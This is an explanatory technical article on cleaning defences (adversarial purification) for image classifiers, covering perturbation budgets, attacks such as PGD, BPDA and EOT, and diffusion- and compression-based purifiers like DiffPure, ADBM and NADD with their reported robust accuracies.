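# Cleaning adversarial inputs with generative models, ensembles and feedback loops

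## What a cleaning defence does and how its robustness is measured

A cleaning defence, also called adversarial purification, protects a machine-learning classifier from inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. Before an input reaches the classifier, a separate model or procedure, the purifier, rewrites it, ideally removing the alteration and leaving the rest unchanged. Nearly all the work concerns image classifiers, and the purifier is usually a generative model that has learned from ordinary images what such images look like. Some designs clean several random copies of an input and take a majority vote over the classifier's predictions. Others combine several purifiers, or add a feedback loop in which the result of one round of cleaning guides the next.

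### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would turn a network's correct answer into a wrong one, and found a hard-to-see change for every image they tried. Random noise does far less damage. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, 51% were still classified correctly, but none were after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

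*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that adversarial examples work largely because many small changes to an input add up. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount, the output rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 0.03 and m = 0.1 the output rises by about 9, although no single value has moved by more than 0.03. The paper argues that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

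The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. The maximum norm, ℓ∞, measures only the largest change to any single value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under this norm a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) allows each value to move by up to 8 levels, for example from 120 to anywhere between 112 and 128. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. A Euclidean budget of 0.5 allows a change of 127 levels in one value, or of about 2.3 levels in all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image.

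Papers on these defences often use three image collections. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, such as frogs and lorries. SVHN holds digits of the same size, cropped from street photographs of house numbers. ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so a percentage measured on one does not apply to the other.

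Clean accuracy is the share of inputs in such a collection that a defence classifies correctly with no attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried. An ordinary network has almost no robustness. In the tests of *TARO* (2026), a recent cleaning method, an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

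Real attackers need not respect any such norm. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend the convention by arguing that a system that fails within a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail under looser conditions too.

### The target is the whole pipeline

Write P for the purifier and f for the classifier. The defended system is then f(P(x)): clean first, classify afterwards. Let y be the correct label, d the perturbation, and L a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to y. The attacker's problem is to

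maximise L(f(P(x + d)), y) over d, with no entry of d larger than ε and every value of x + d still a valid pixel value.

The expression includes P, so an attacker who leaves it out and maximises L(f(x + d), y) is solving a different problem, and a defender learns very little from the result. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, using a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet-style pictures. Perturbations computed on the classifier alone fooled the undefended classifier every time. The team then added DiffPure, a purifier that adds random noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model (a generative model trained to take out noise step by step). With DiffPure in place, the same perturbations succeeded on 6.0% of images, barely above its 4.8% error rate with no attack. But when the team computed perturbations through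 the classifier and a different, faster diffusion purifier together, success against DiffPure rose to 63.6%.

For this reason, Carlini and colleagues see no reason to test a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it. A proper test uses an adaptive attack, which is one designed against that defence.

A threat model states what a defence is supposed to withstand, including how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the classifier, the purifier and all their parameters, but not the random numbers that the defence will draw at prediction time. A defence can legitimately rely on keeping those numbers secret, but not on hiding a fixed random vector that it adds to every output, because an attacker can work out that vector by comparing outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, typically of the classifier but not of the purifier. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes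 adversarial examples on another system, the surrogate, and uses them unchanged on the target.

Transfer attacks often succeed. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations through their fast purifier, and these succeeded against eight other purifiers at rates between 58.0% and 96.2%. The attacker had the target classifier throughout, so the test was closer to grey-box than to blind transfer. Success also depends heavily on the surrogate. When a simple averaging filter replaced the diffusion surrogate, success against DiffPure dropped to 7.4%. If a defender reports that transfer attacks failed, the reason may only be a poor choice of surrogate.

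### Gradient attacks: FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single full-sized step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Suppose two pixels have values of 0.50 and 0.20 and gradients of +0.7 and −0.01. FGSM at 8/255 moves them to 0.531 and 0.169, changing both by the same amount because it uses only the sign of each gradient. The gradient at the original image may no longer be accurate once the image has moved, and some defences resist FGSM almost perfectly but are easy to fool with other attacks.

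Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. With step size α,

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L at x_t)),

where Π clips any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients would do much better.

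That was somewhat optimistic about PGD as people actually run it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a classifier is almost certain of the right label, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD makes no progress. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed suite of four attacks: two versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one of which uses a loss unaffected by the scale of the classifier's outputs; an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label; and an attack that uses no gradients and only queries the model. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases. Croce and Hein offered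 it as a minimum test, although a paper may present it as the final one.

### BPDA and EOT

Cleaning hinders all these attacks because a purifier may have no usable gradient or may behave differently on every run, but there is a standard way to work around each obstacle.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, but when computing the gradient replaces it with something simple and differentiable. Since a purifier should return roughly the image it received, the usual stand-in is the identity, P(x) ≈ x, which gives

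∇ₓ L(f(P(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y) at z = P(x).

For example, a purifier might round each value to the nearest tenth, and the loss might depend on one purified pixel, z, as 5z². If the pixel's original value is x = 0.43, the purifier returns 0.4. The true gradient is zero because a tiny change in x does not change the rounded value. BPDA instead uses the slope of 5z² at 0.4, which is 4, so the attacker raises the pixel. Raising it by 0.03, which is within the 8/255 limit, brings x to 0.46. The purifier then returns 0.5, and the loss rises from 0.8 to 1.25.

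Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised it for physical objects, which have to fool a classifier from any angle and in any light. Their 3D-printed turtle passed for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Against a random purifier, the attacker averages the gradient over n runs with independent random draws r₁ to rₙ:

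∇ₓ E[L(f(P_r(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(P_rᵢ(x)), y)

If four runs give +3, −1, +2 and 0 for some pixel, the average is +1 and the attacker raises it. An attacker who had made only the second run would have lowered it. Averaging over several runs takes more computation. The BPDA and EOT attack in *TARO* uses 50 steps with 15 samples each, so it runs the purifier 750 times for a single image.

The right attack depends on how the purifier works. For a smooth, deterministic purifier, AutoAttack or PGD through the whole of f(P(x)) is a reasonable starting point. If the purifier is random, the attack also needs EOT. BPDA with the identity suits filters and image compression, which change images little, but it suits diffusion purifiers badly because they make structured changes even to clean images. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why BPDA with EOT succeeded 77.6% of the time against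 an averaging filter and 15.8% against DiffPure in their tests. The comparison is indirect because they computed all the perturbations through a diffusion surrogate.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. They measured robust accuracy of 81.45% under BPDA, 63.60% under AutoAttack, and 46.84% under PGD with EOT, using gradients from a shortened copy of the cleaning process for the last of these (gradients through long cleaning processes are hard to obtain). They recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for evaluating diffusion purifiers.

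### Why a measured figure is only an upper bound

The same unchanged defence thus has three measured robust accuracies, and the lowest is closest to the true figure, which is the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget works. A successful attack shows that a working perturbation exists, but when an attack fails, there may be none or the search may have missed it. If an attack breaks 300 of 1,000 images, measured robust accuracy is 70%. If another 200 images have adversarial examples that the attack missed, the true figure is 50%. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, but Carlini and colleagues note that proofs cover only specific inputs and usually certify far less robustness than the best unproven defences appear to have.

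The gap between published and re-tested robustness is often large. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Almost all had been published with an adaptive evaluation, but a common fault was that the defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that optimise the input or the model during prediction, and found that the published robustness figure was too high for all nine.

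Behind many of these errors lies gradient masking: a defence looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack, although adversarial examples still exist. Purifiers are prone to it by construction. Rounding and compression destroy gradients, random noise scrambles them, and many repeated steps can shrink them to nothing or blow them up. In their 2018 study Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine recent defences depended on such effects; they broke six completely and one in part. They list five symptoms:

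- a single-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to gradients does better than a white-box attack;
- an attacker with an unlimited budget still fails on some images;
- random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
- a larger budget does not bring more success.

The absence of symptoms is only weak evidence that a cleaning defence's gradients are reliable. Carlini and colleagues observe that gradient-free attacks do poorly against randomised models, so a noisy purifier can pass a check based on these attacks even when its gradients are misleading.

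### The alternative: adversarial training

The main alternative to cleaning is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Formally, the aim is to find weights that minimise the average of the worst loss within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way. At a budget of 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy for the best ordinary model. Cleaning leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a purifier, which in the usual diffusion designs is trained only on ordinary images. Much of its appeal is that an operator can place a purifier in front of an existing classifier without retraining it, and nobody has to decide in advance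 which attack to train against. Adversarial training does require that choice, and a classifier trained on maximum-norm perturbations gains only limited protection against other kinds. The drawback of cleaning is that it adds computation to every prediction.

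## Choosing the generative model that does the cleaning

The early purifiers all relied on the assumption that adversarial examples lie just outside the region that ordinary images occupy, so moving an input back into that region should undo the attack. They differed in how they represented the region and how they moved inputs back into it.

### Autoencoders, GANs and pixel likelihoods

MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed in 2017, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images rebuilds those well and others badly. MagNet rejected any input that differed too much from its rebuilt version, and passed the rebuilt versions of the rest to the classifier. It picked at random among several autoencoders so that attackers couldn't predict which one it would use. Nicholas Carlini and David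 Wagner broke it the same year. They trained their own autoencoders, computed perturbations that fooled the classifier whichever of them rebuilt the image, and found that these also worked on MagNet with only slightly larger changes to the image.

Defense-GAN (2018) replaced the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The part that matters here is the generator G, which turns a short vector z, the latent code, into an image. To clean an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the code that minimises

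‖G(z) − x‖²

by gradient descent from several random starting points, and then classifies G(z) instead of x. The perturbation should disappear because the generator can produce only natural-looking images. In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues showed that this is not enough. They found images that the generator could produce and the classifier still got wrong, and even a perfect search would return these unchanged. The real search was imperfect, which made the attack harder, and Defense-GAN was the one defence that they broke only in part. An imperfect search is a poor thing to rely on, though, because it damages ordinary images too.

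PixelDefend (2018) used a model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, assigning a probability to every level from 0 to 255. The purifier goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance. For example, if the allowed distance is 16, a pixel with the value 120 becomes 128 when the model gives 128 the highest probability in that range. Choosing a maximum thousands of times in a row leaves no useful gradient, and BPDA was designed for this situation. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) lists PixelDefend at 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9% robust accuracy under a BPDA attack.

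### Following the score: ADP

Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), which Yoon and colleagues published in 2021, repeatedly moves the whole image a small step towards more probable images, rather than searching for a nearest image or fixing pixels one at a time. The direction of each step comes from the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. Suppose a pixel's value across ordinary images follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. At 0.6 its score is (0.5 − 0.6)/0.1² = −10, so a step of size 0.005 moves the pixel to 0.55.

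ADP first adds random noise ξ with a standard deviation of 0.25, then takes ten steps using a network s that has learned to approximate the score:

x₀ = x + ξ,  xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ₋₁ · s(xᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, 10

The step size α adapts to the image. ADP repeats the procedure ten times with fresh noise, averages the classifier's probabilities for each label across the ten cleaned copies, and returns the label with the highest average. Each prediction takes ten runs of the classifier and 200 of the score network, including an extra score network run to set each step size. In the tests by Croce and colleagues, ADP was 176 times slower than the classifier alone.

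Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71% robust accuracy for ADP on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Their strongest attack combined PGD, EOT and BPDA, and treated the cleaning as the identity function when computing gradients. Croce and colleagues pointed out that this approximation was unnecessary, since ADP consists only of passes through networks that the attacker can differentiate. They computed the real gradient, averaged it over 200 random runs at each step, and brought robust accuracy down to 33.7% with only ten steps of a PGD variant. Lee and Kim later measured 33.48% with their own attack. The classifier has 0% robust accuracy without ADP, so the defence does help, but its robust accuracy is about half of what Yoon and colleagues reported.

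### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues (2022), starts by adding noise, as ADP does, but replaces ADP's score steps with a diffusion model. During training, the developer adds a known amount of Gaussian noise to ordinary images and teaches a network to predict that noise from the noisy images. The loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise.

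Cleaning begins with the forward process. Given an input x, DiffPure draws a noise image n, in which every value comes independently from a standard normal distribution, and computes

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n.

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the step t grows. In the usual schedule, which Lee and Kim also use, each of 1,000 steps adds noise with a variance that rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Image generation starts from pure noise at step 1,000, but DiffPure goes only to step 100 on CIFAR-10. At that step, a is about 0.897, so the image keeps 94.7% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1.

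The reverse process then removes the noise. If the network's guess at the noise is n̂, the corresponding guess at the clean image is

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a) · n̂) / √a.

A pixel with the value 0.50 and a noise draw of 1.25 becomes 0.947 · 0.50 + 0.321 · 1.25 = 0.875 after noising. If the network predicts a noise draw of 1.20, the recovered value is (0.875 − 0.321 · 1.20)/0.947 = 0.52. Removing all the noise in one step tends to produce a blurred average of the possible original images, so DiffPure removes it gradually and makes a new prediction at each step.

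The choice of sampler matters if the operator wants to save time by running fewer reverse steps. The original sampler, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise after each step, and a later one, DDIM, does not. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared them on CIFAR-10. DDPM gave 90.49% clean and 45.83% robust accuracy with 100 steps, but only 68.75% and 31.25% with five. DDIM gave 91.80% and 41.41% with a single step. DDIM is therefore the better choice when there is time for only a few steps, though running DDPM for longer may add a few points of robust accuracy.

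### Does the noise hide the perturbation?

Nie and colleagues justify the method by proving that the distributions of ordinary and attacked images grow more alike as the forward process adds noise to both. With enough noise the two are nearly the same, so a model that can restore noised ordinary images should restore noised attacked ones equally well.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee that the restored image will belong to the right class. It can look like a natural picture of something else. Li and colleagues object that the two distributions still differ noticeably at the noise levels DiffPure can use. They add that DiffPure's bound on the distance between the cleaned image and the original is always larger than the perturbation, so it cannot be used to show that the perturbation has been removed.

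For example, a perturbation budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, on the −1 to 1 scale, because that range is twice as wide as 0 to 1. By step 100, the forward process has shrunk this to 0.059 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise is more than five times as large as the perturbation, so it hides the perturbation in any single pixel value.

However, the perturbation is a fixed pattern across all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, whereas the noise is drawn independently for each value. Suppose the attacker has moved every value by the full budget, and somebody who knows the pattern adds up the noised values, flipping the sign of those the attacker lowered. The perturbation contributes 0.059 · 3,072, or about 183, to the sum. The noise contributes a random total with a standard deviation of only 0.32 · √3,072, or about 17.8, because positive and negative draws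 largely cancel. The attack has therefore shifted the noised image by about ten standard deviations along the direction of the perturbation. Somebody who knew both the original image and the pattern could tell the noised clean version from the noised attacked one with about one error in seven million tries.

This calculation does not contradict the theorem, because it concerns one fixed image and the theorem concerns whole distributions. Ordinary images also differ from one another along the attack direction, and a purifier has no access to the original image. A shift that is obvious beside the original may therefore be unremarkable among all the images the input could have been. But the calculation does rule out the simplest account of DiffPure, in which the noise removes the perturbation and the diffusion model reconstructs the original image. The perturbation is still present when denoising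 begins. Whether it survives depends on whether the network treats it as noise or as part of the image, and a white-box attacker can search for perturbations that the network treats as part of the image.

Adding enough noise to overcome this would also obscure much of the image. On the same schedule, the shift doesn't fall to one standard deviation until about step 500, where the image keeps 28% of its contrast under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96.

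### Choosing the noise level

Li and colleagues measured DiffPure's gains and losses between steps 100 and 150. They used DDIM with five reverse steps, a budget of 8/255, and 200 steps of PGD that averaged 20 noise draws at each step. The second and third columns below show the results of the calculation above for each setting.

| Forward steps | Standard deviation of noise | Shift of one fixed image, in standard deviations | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
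|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 10.3 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 110 | 0.35 | 9.3 | 91.21% | 43.75% |
| 120 | 0.38 | 8.5 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
| 130 | 0.41 | 7.8 | 89.84% | 47.85% |
| 140 | 0.43 | 7.2 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| 150 | 0.46 | 6.7 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

The tests used 512 images and repeated runs vary by about a point, so the gap between neighbouring rows means little, but the overall trend is clear enough. Fifty more steps lower clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raise robust accuracy by 6.9 points. If all errors are equally bad, the extra steps help only when attackers send more than about 40% of the inputs. Most operators would make fewer mistakes overall with the lower setting, although one who fears a single successful attack more than many ordinary errors may still prefer the higher one.

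Lee and Kim varied the number of forward steps from 30 to 300 and found that robust accuracy rose up to 200 steps and then declined. Robust accuracy has to fall eventually, because a defence that can no longer classify clean images correctly will also fail on attacked ones.

Part of the damage seems avoidable in principle. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, split images into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). Across several models and attacks, the damage from adversarial perturbations increased with frequency. The forward process disturbs every frequency more with each step. DiffPure therefore damages the coarse patterns, which the attacker has hardly changed, in order to clean the fine detail. To limit this damage, some later designs use the input to guide the denoising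 or set the noise level separately for each image.

### Purifiers trained on adversarial examples

Another response is to keep the noise low and teach the diffusion model what an attacked image looks like. This is the idea of ADBM, the adversarial diffusion bridge model. In ordinary training the network sees a noised clean image and has to predict the noise n. Li and colleagues instead start from an image that carries a perturbation d, and ask the network to predict the noise and a multiple of the perturbation together. At the noisiest step the target is

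n + √(a / (1 − a)) · d.

If the network predicts this exactly, the formula for x̂ subtracts d along with the noise and returns the clean image. At step 100 the multiple is about 2.95. At earlier steps the target and the noised input both contain less of the perturbation, so it fades out on the way back to the clean image.

The perturbations come from a three-step PGD attack designed to make a fixed classifier misclassify the network's current estimate of the clean image. The team draws the noise and the diffusion step number once per training update and keeps them fixed during the attack, so the attack doesn't need to average over random runs. Leaving out the classifier, the fixed noise or the fixed step number removed most of the benefit. Training starts from an existing diffusion model and takes about a tenth as many updates as the original training.

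On CIFAR-10, under the same attack as in the table above, ADBM modestly improved robust accuracy, from DiffPure's 42.2% to 47.7%, with an uncertainty of about two points on each figure. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 91.9%. Li and colleagues also prove that ADBM would remove perturbations perfectly in a single step if its training loss reached zero, but its measured robust accuracy is far from that ideal. The loss is also an average over perturbations found during training, and an attacker can look for others.

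The main advantage of cleaning is that nobody has to choose an attack in advance, and ADBM seems to keep much of that advantage even though it trains on attacks. It saw only perturbations limited by the maximum norm in training, yet it also beat DiffPure by 5.3 points when the limit applied to the sum of all changes, and by 2.5 points under a Euclidean limit. Adversarially trained classifiers in the same comparison reached 64% to 71% accuracy against the kind of attack they had trained on, well above ADBM, but only 8% to 12% when the limit applied to the sum of changes, where ADBM reached 49.6%.

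Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, report a larger gain from the same general idea with a different cleaner. They use masked autoencoders, networks that fill in hidden patches of an image by looking at the visible ones. Small adversarial perturbations upset these networks badly: they draw on distant, irrelevant patches and fill the gaps with the wrong content. The reconstruction error therefore works as an alarm, and AMRM-Pure cleans an image by changing it in whatever direction turns the alarm down:

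x ← x − λ · sign(∇ₓ reconstruction error)

The method repeats this a set number of times and clips the result so that the image cannot change much. The stronger version takes its error from MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns from masked images. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10, it had 50.57% robust accuracy at 8/255. After the team fine-tuned the model with a classification loss, robust accuracy rose to 62.13%, and clean accuracy was 93.11%. The attack was again PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws.

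The obvious plan for an attacker who knows this design is to find a perturbation that fools the classifier but keeps the reconstruction error low, so that the purifier has nothing to correct. Dou and colleagues tried this and found it weaker than the standard attack. Accuracy stayed at 87% to 88% even when nine tenths of the weight went to fooling the classifier. That result is hard to believe, because with such a weighting the goal is almost the same as in the standard attack, which cut accuracy to between 50% and 62%. The joint attack should have come much closer to that range. It was probably a poor implementation of a good idea, and someone else should try it again before anyone relies on the 62.13%.

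### Amplifying the noise: NADD

Unlike ADBM, Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defense (NADD) adds far more noise than DiffPure. It uses a newer family of diffusion models that add noise without shrinking the image. It worked best on CIFAR-10 with noise of standard deviation 16, which is nearly fifty times as much, relative to the image, as DiffPure adds at step 100. In the worked case, the shift along the attack direction would fall from ten standard deviations to about 0.2. This much noise hides both the perturbation and the picture.

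NADD recovers the picture by steering the reverse process towards a target, which is the input x plus a small random vector u. Each reverse step mixes the movement that the diffusion model proposes with one straight towards the target. The weight on the target shrinks as the noise level falls and reaches zero at a noise level of about 0.585, after which the diffusion model finishes alone. NADD can also inject fresh noise at each reverse step, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered clean accuracy.

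Nguyen and colleagues attribute the method's success to the random vector, which places the target in a ring around the input, near enough to keep the class and far enough away to avoid rebuilding the attack. The sizes do not fit this explanation very well. The best outer radius in their experiments was between 0.4 and 1.0, while a full 8/255 perturbation on CIFAR-10 has a Euclidean length of 1.7 on a 0 to 1 scale and twice that on a −1 to 1 scale. A random vector will rarely point against the perturbation, so the target still contains nearly all of it. The early stop seems to matter more. When the team kept the pull towards the target on until the end, the model rebuilt the perturbation and robust accuracy was close to zero. Stopping earlier raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, so the old trade-off remains and now depends on the stopping time.

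With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, NADD had 90.22% clean accuracy and 59.52% robust accuracy at 8/255 under PGD with EOT. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% robust accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack. The ImageNet figures they list for other purifiers come from Lee and Kim, who used PGD with EOT. That is usually the stronger test for these defences, so it is unclear what the 44.23% should be compared with. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD for future work. An obvious candidate would concentrate on the path through the target, which carries the attacker's input past the noise.

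Most of these purifiers have results with the same classifier, WideResNet-70-16, the same budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws:

| Purifier | Measured by | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Lee and Kim | 86.76% | 37.11% |
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 90.43% | 51.13% |
| DiffPure, five DDIM steps | Li and colleagues | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| ADBM, five DDIM steps | Li and colleagues | 91.9% | 47.7% |
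| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT | Dou and colleagues | 94.91% | 52.07% |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT, fine-tuned | Dou and colleagues | 93.85% | 63.94% |
| NADD | Nguyen and colleagues | 90.68% | 60.01% |

The two rows for DiffPure are nine points apart because the teams used different samplers and computed the attacker's gradients differently. A gap of that size between purifiers tested by different teams therefore proves little about which is better. Comparisons within one team are more reliable, and these favour fine-tuning on the classifier's errors, which added 5.5 points for ADBM and almost 12 for AMRM-Pure. The two highest figures, for NADD and the fine-tuned AMRM-Pure, come only from the teams that built those purifiers.

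### Compression as a cleaner

Cleaning with lossy image compression takes much less computation. The encoder discards detail that people hardly notice, which may include the perturbation, and the decoder rebuilds a full image from the rest. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several such codecs in front of ImageNet classifiers. They attacked with PGD through the codec and with a form of BPDA that took its gradients from a separate network trained to imitate the codec.

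Most of the codecs failed. With a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, the best ten-step attack left JPEG with 5.19% robust accuracy, and 400 steps left it with 0.26%. A neural codec called Hyperprior appeared robust at first, with about 79% accuracy both with and without a PGD attack. Räber and colleagues then replaced its gradients with random numbers, and the attack did no worse, so the real gradients had been of no use to the attacker. With gradients from the imitation network, robust accuracy fell to 0.98%. Builders can use the same check on their own defenses. If random gradients work as well as the real ones, the measured accuracy is not evidence of robustness.

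Codecs designed for realism did better. An ordinary codec is designed to match the original pixel by pixel, which leads to blur and other artefacts. A realistic one replaces what the encoder discarded with plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves. The codec CRDR has a setting that controls realism, which allows a fair comparison. Under 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, its robust accuracy was 7.68% with low realism and 19.22% with high realism. At 8/255 the figures were 1.52% and 6.46%. High realism also raised clean accuracy, from 46.14% to 62.02%, but this explains only part of the difference. Of the images classified correctly before the 4/255 attack, about a sixth were still classified correctly after it at low realism and almost a third at high realism.

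The robustness of high-realism CRDR depends heavily on the number of attack steps. After ten steps it was still 36.10% at 4/255, not far below the figures for the diffusion purifiers that Räber and colleagues compared it with. After 400 steps it had fallen by almost half. CRDR cleans images thousands of times faster than Lee and Kim's purifier, but it does not help classifiers that are already robust. When the team placed it in front of eleven leading adversarially trained models, accuracy fell for every one of them.

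## Attacking a cleaner: gradients through many steps

More attack steps help only if each one follows a useful gradient, and a purifier that runs a large network a hundred times makes that gradient hard to compute. A white-box attack on a purifier goes as follows:

1. Run the whole defence, purifier and classifier, on the current image with fresh random numbers.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image that entered the purifier.
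3. Repeat both with new random numbers and average the gradients (EOT).
4. Take a PGD step, clip the image to the perturbation budget, and start again.
5. After the last step, test the result on the real defence, with random numbers that played no part in the attack.

Most of the overstated figures below come from a bad gradient in the second step.

### Why the gradient is hard to compute

Backpropagation computes gradients by storing the intermediate results of every layer on the way forward, then using them to work backwards from the loss. DiffPure runs its diffusion network 100 times on a CIFAR-10 image, so storing these results takes about 100 times as much memory as for a single run. Lee and Kim could fit no more than 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of graphics memory. The attack is also slow in one of their experiments, which takes almost ten days on one A100 processor with 30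 network runs per cleaning, 200 attack steps and 20 noise draws per step.

Long chains of steps can also shrink or inflate the gradient. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out that DiffPure's repeated passes through a deep network add up to thousands of layers. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a new factor at every step. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 in some direction shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 increases it almost 14,000-fold.

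Randomness also makes these purifiers harder to attack. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was 69.04% when the attack used one noise draw per step and 55.96% when it averaged ten. They also gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence was about to use, which an ordinary white-box attacker does not have, and the diffusion purifiers they tested this way lost most of their robustness. So a working perturbation usually exists for any one draw, but it is hard to find one that works for most draws at once. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers owe their robustness mainly to randomness and are rather poor at removing perturbations.

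### Four ways to get a gradient

The option that requires the least compute is BPDA with the identity. Croce and colleagues warn that this can work less well for purifiers with many iterations. Each iteration can take the purifier a little further from the identity.

The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used to test DiffPure, treats denoising as a continuous path that follows a differential equation. It stores only the end of the path, so memory use stays constant however long the path is. It then solves a second equation backwards to rebuild the path and compute the gradient together. In theory the gradient is exact, but a numerical solver moves in finite steps, so the rebuilt path can drift away from the real one, which makes the gradient inaccurate. Suppose each of ten steps reduces a value by a tenth of its current size, taking it from 1 to 0.349. A simple solver going backwards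 adds a tenth of the current value at each step and arrives at 0.904 instead of 1. The method also needs a continuous process, so it does not apply to purifiers that use a fixed set of discrete steps.

Lee and Kim proposed computing gradients through a surrogate process, a shortened copy of the purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Against DiffPure's 100 steps they used 20, each five times as large. The gradient is exact for the copy, so it only approximates the gradient of the real defence. The attacker uses the copy to build the perturbation, then tests it on the full-length purifier.

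Checkpointing gives the exact gradient but adds about one forward run of computation. The attacker first runs the purifier and saves only the image after each step. For CIFAR-10, 100 such images take up about 1.2 megabytes. The attacker then reruns the last step from its saved starting image, this time recording every layer, moves the gradient back through that step and deletes the records. The attacker does the same for each earlier step until the gradient reaches the input, so memory holds the records of only one step at a time. Kang and colleagues introduced this technique to attacks on diffusion purifiers and could handle 1,000 steps on a single graphics card, while the earlier approach could not reach 30.

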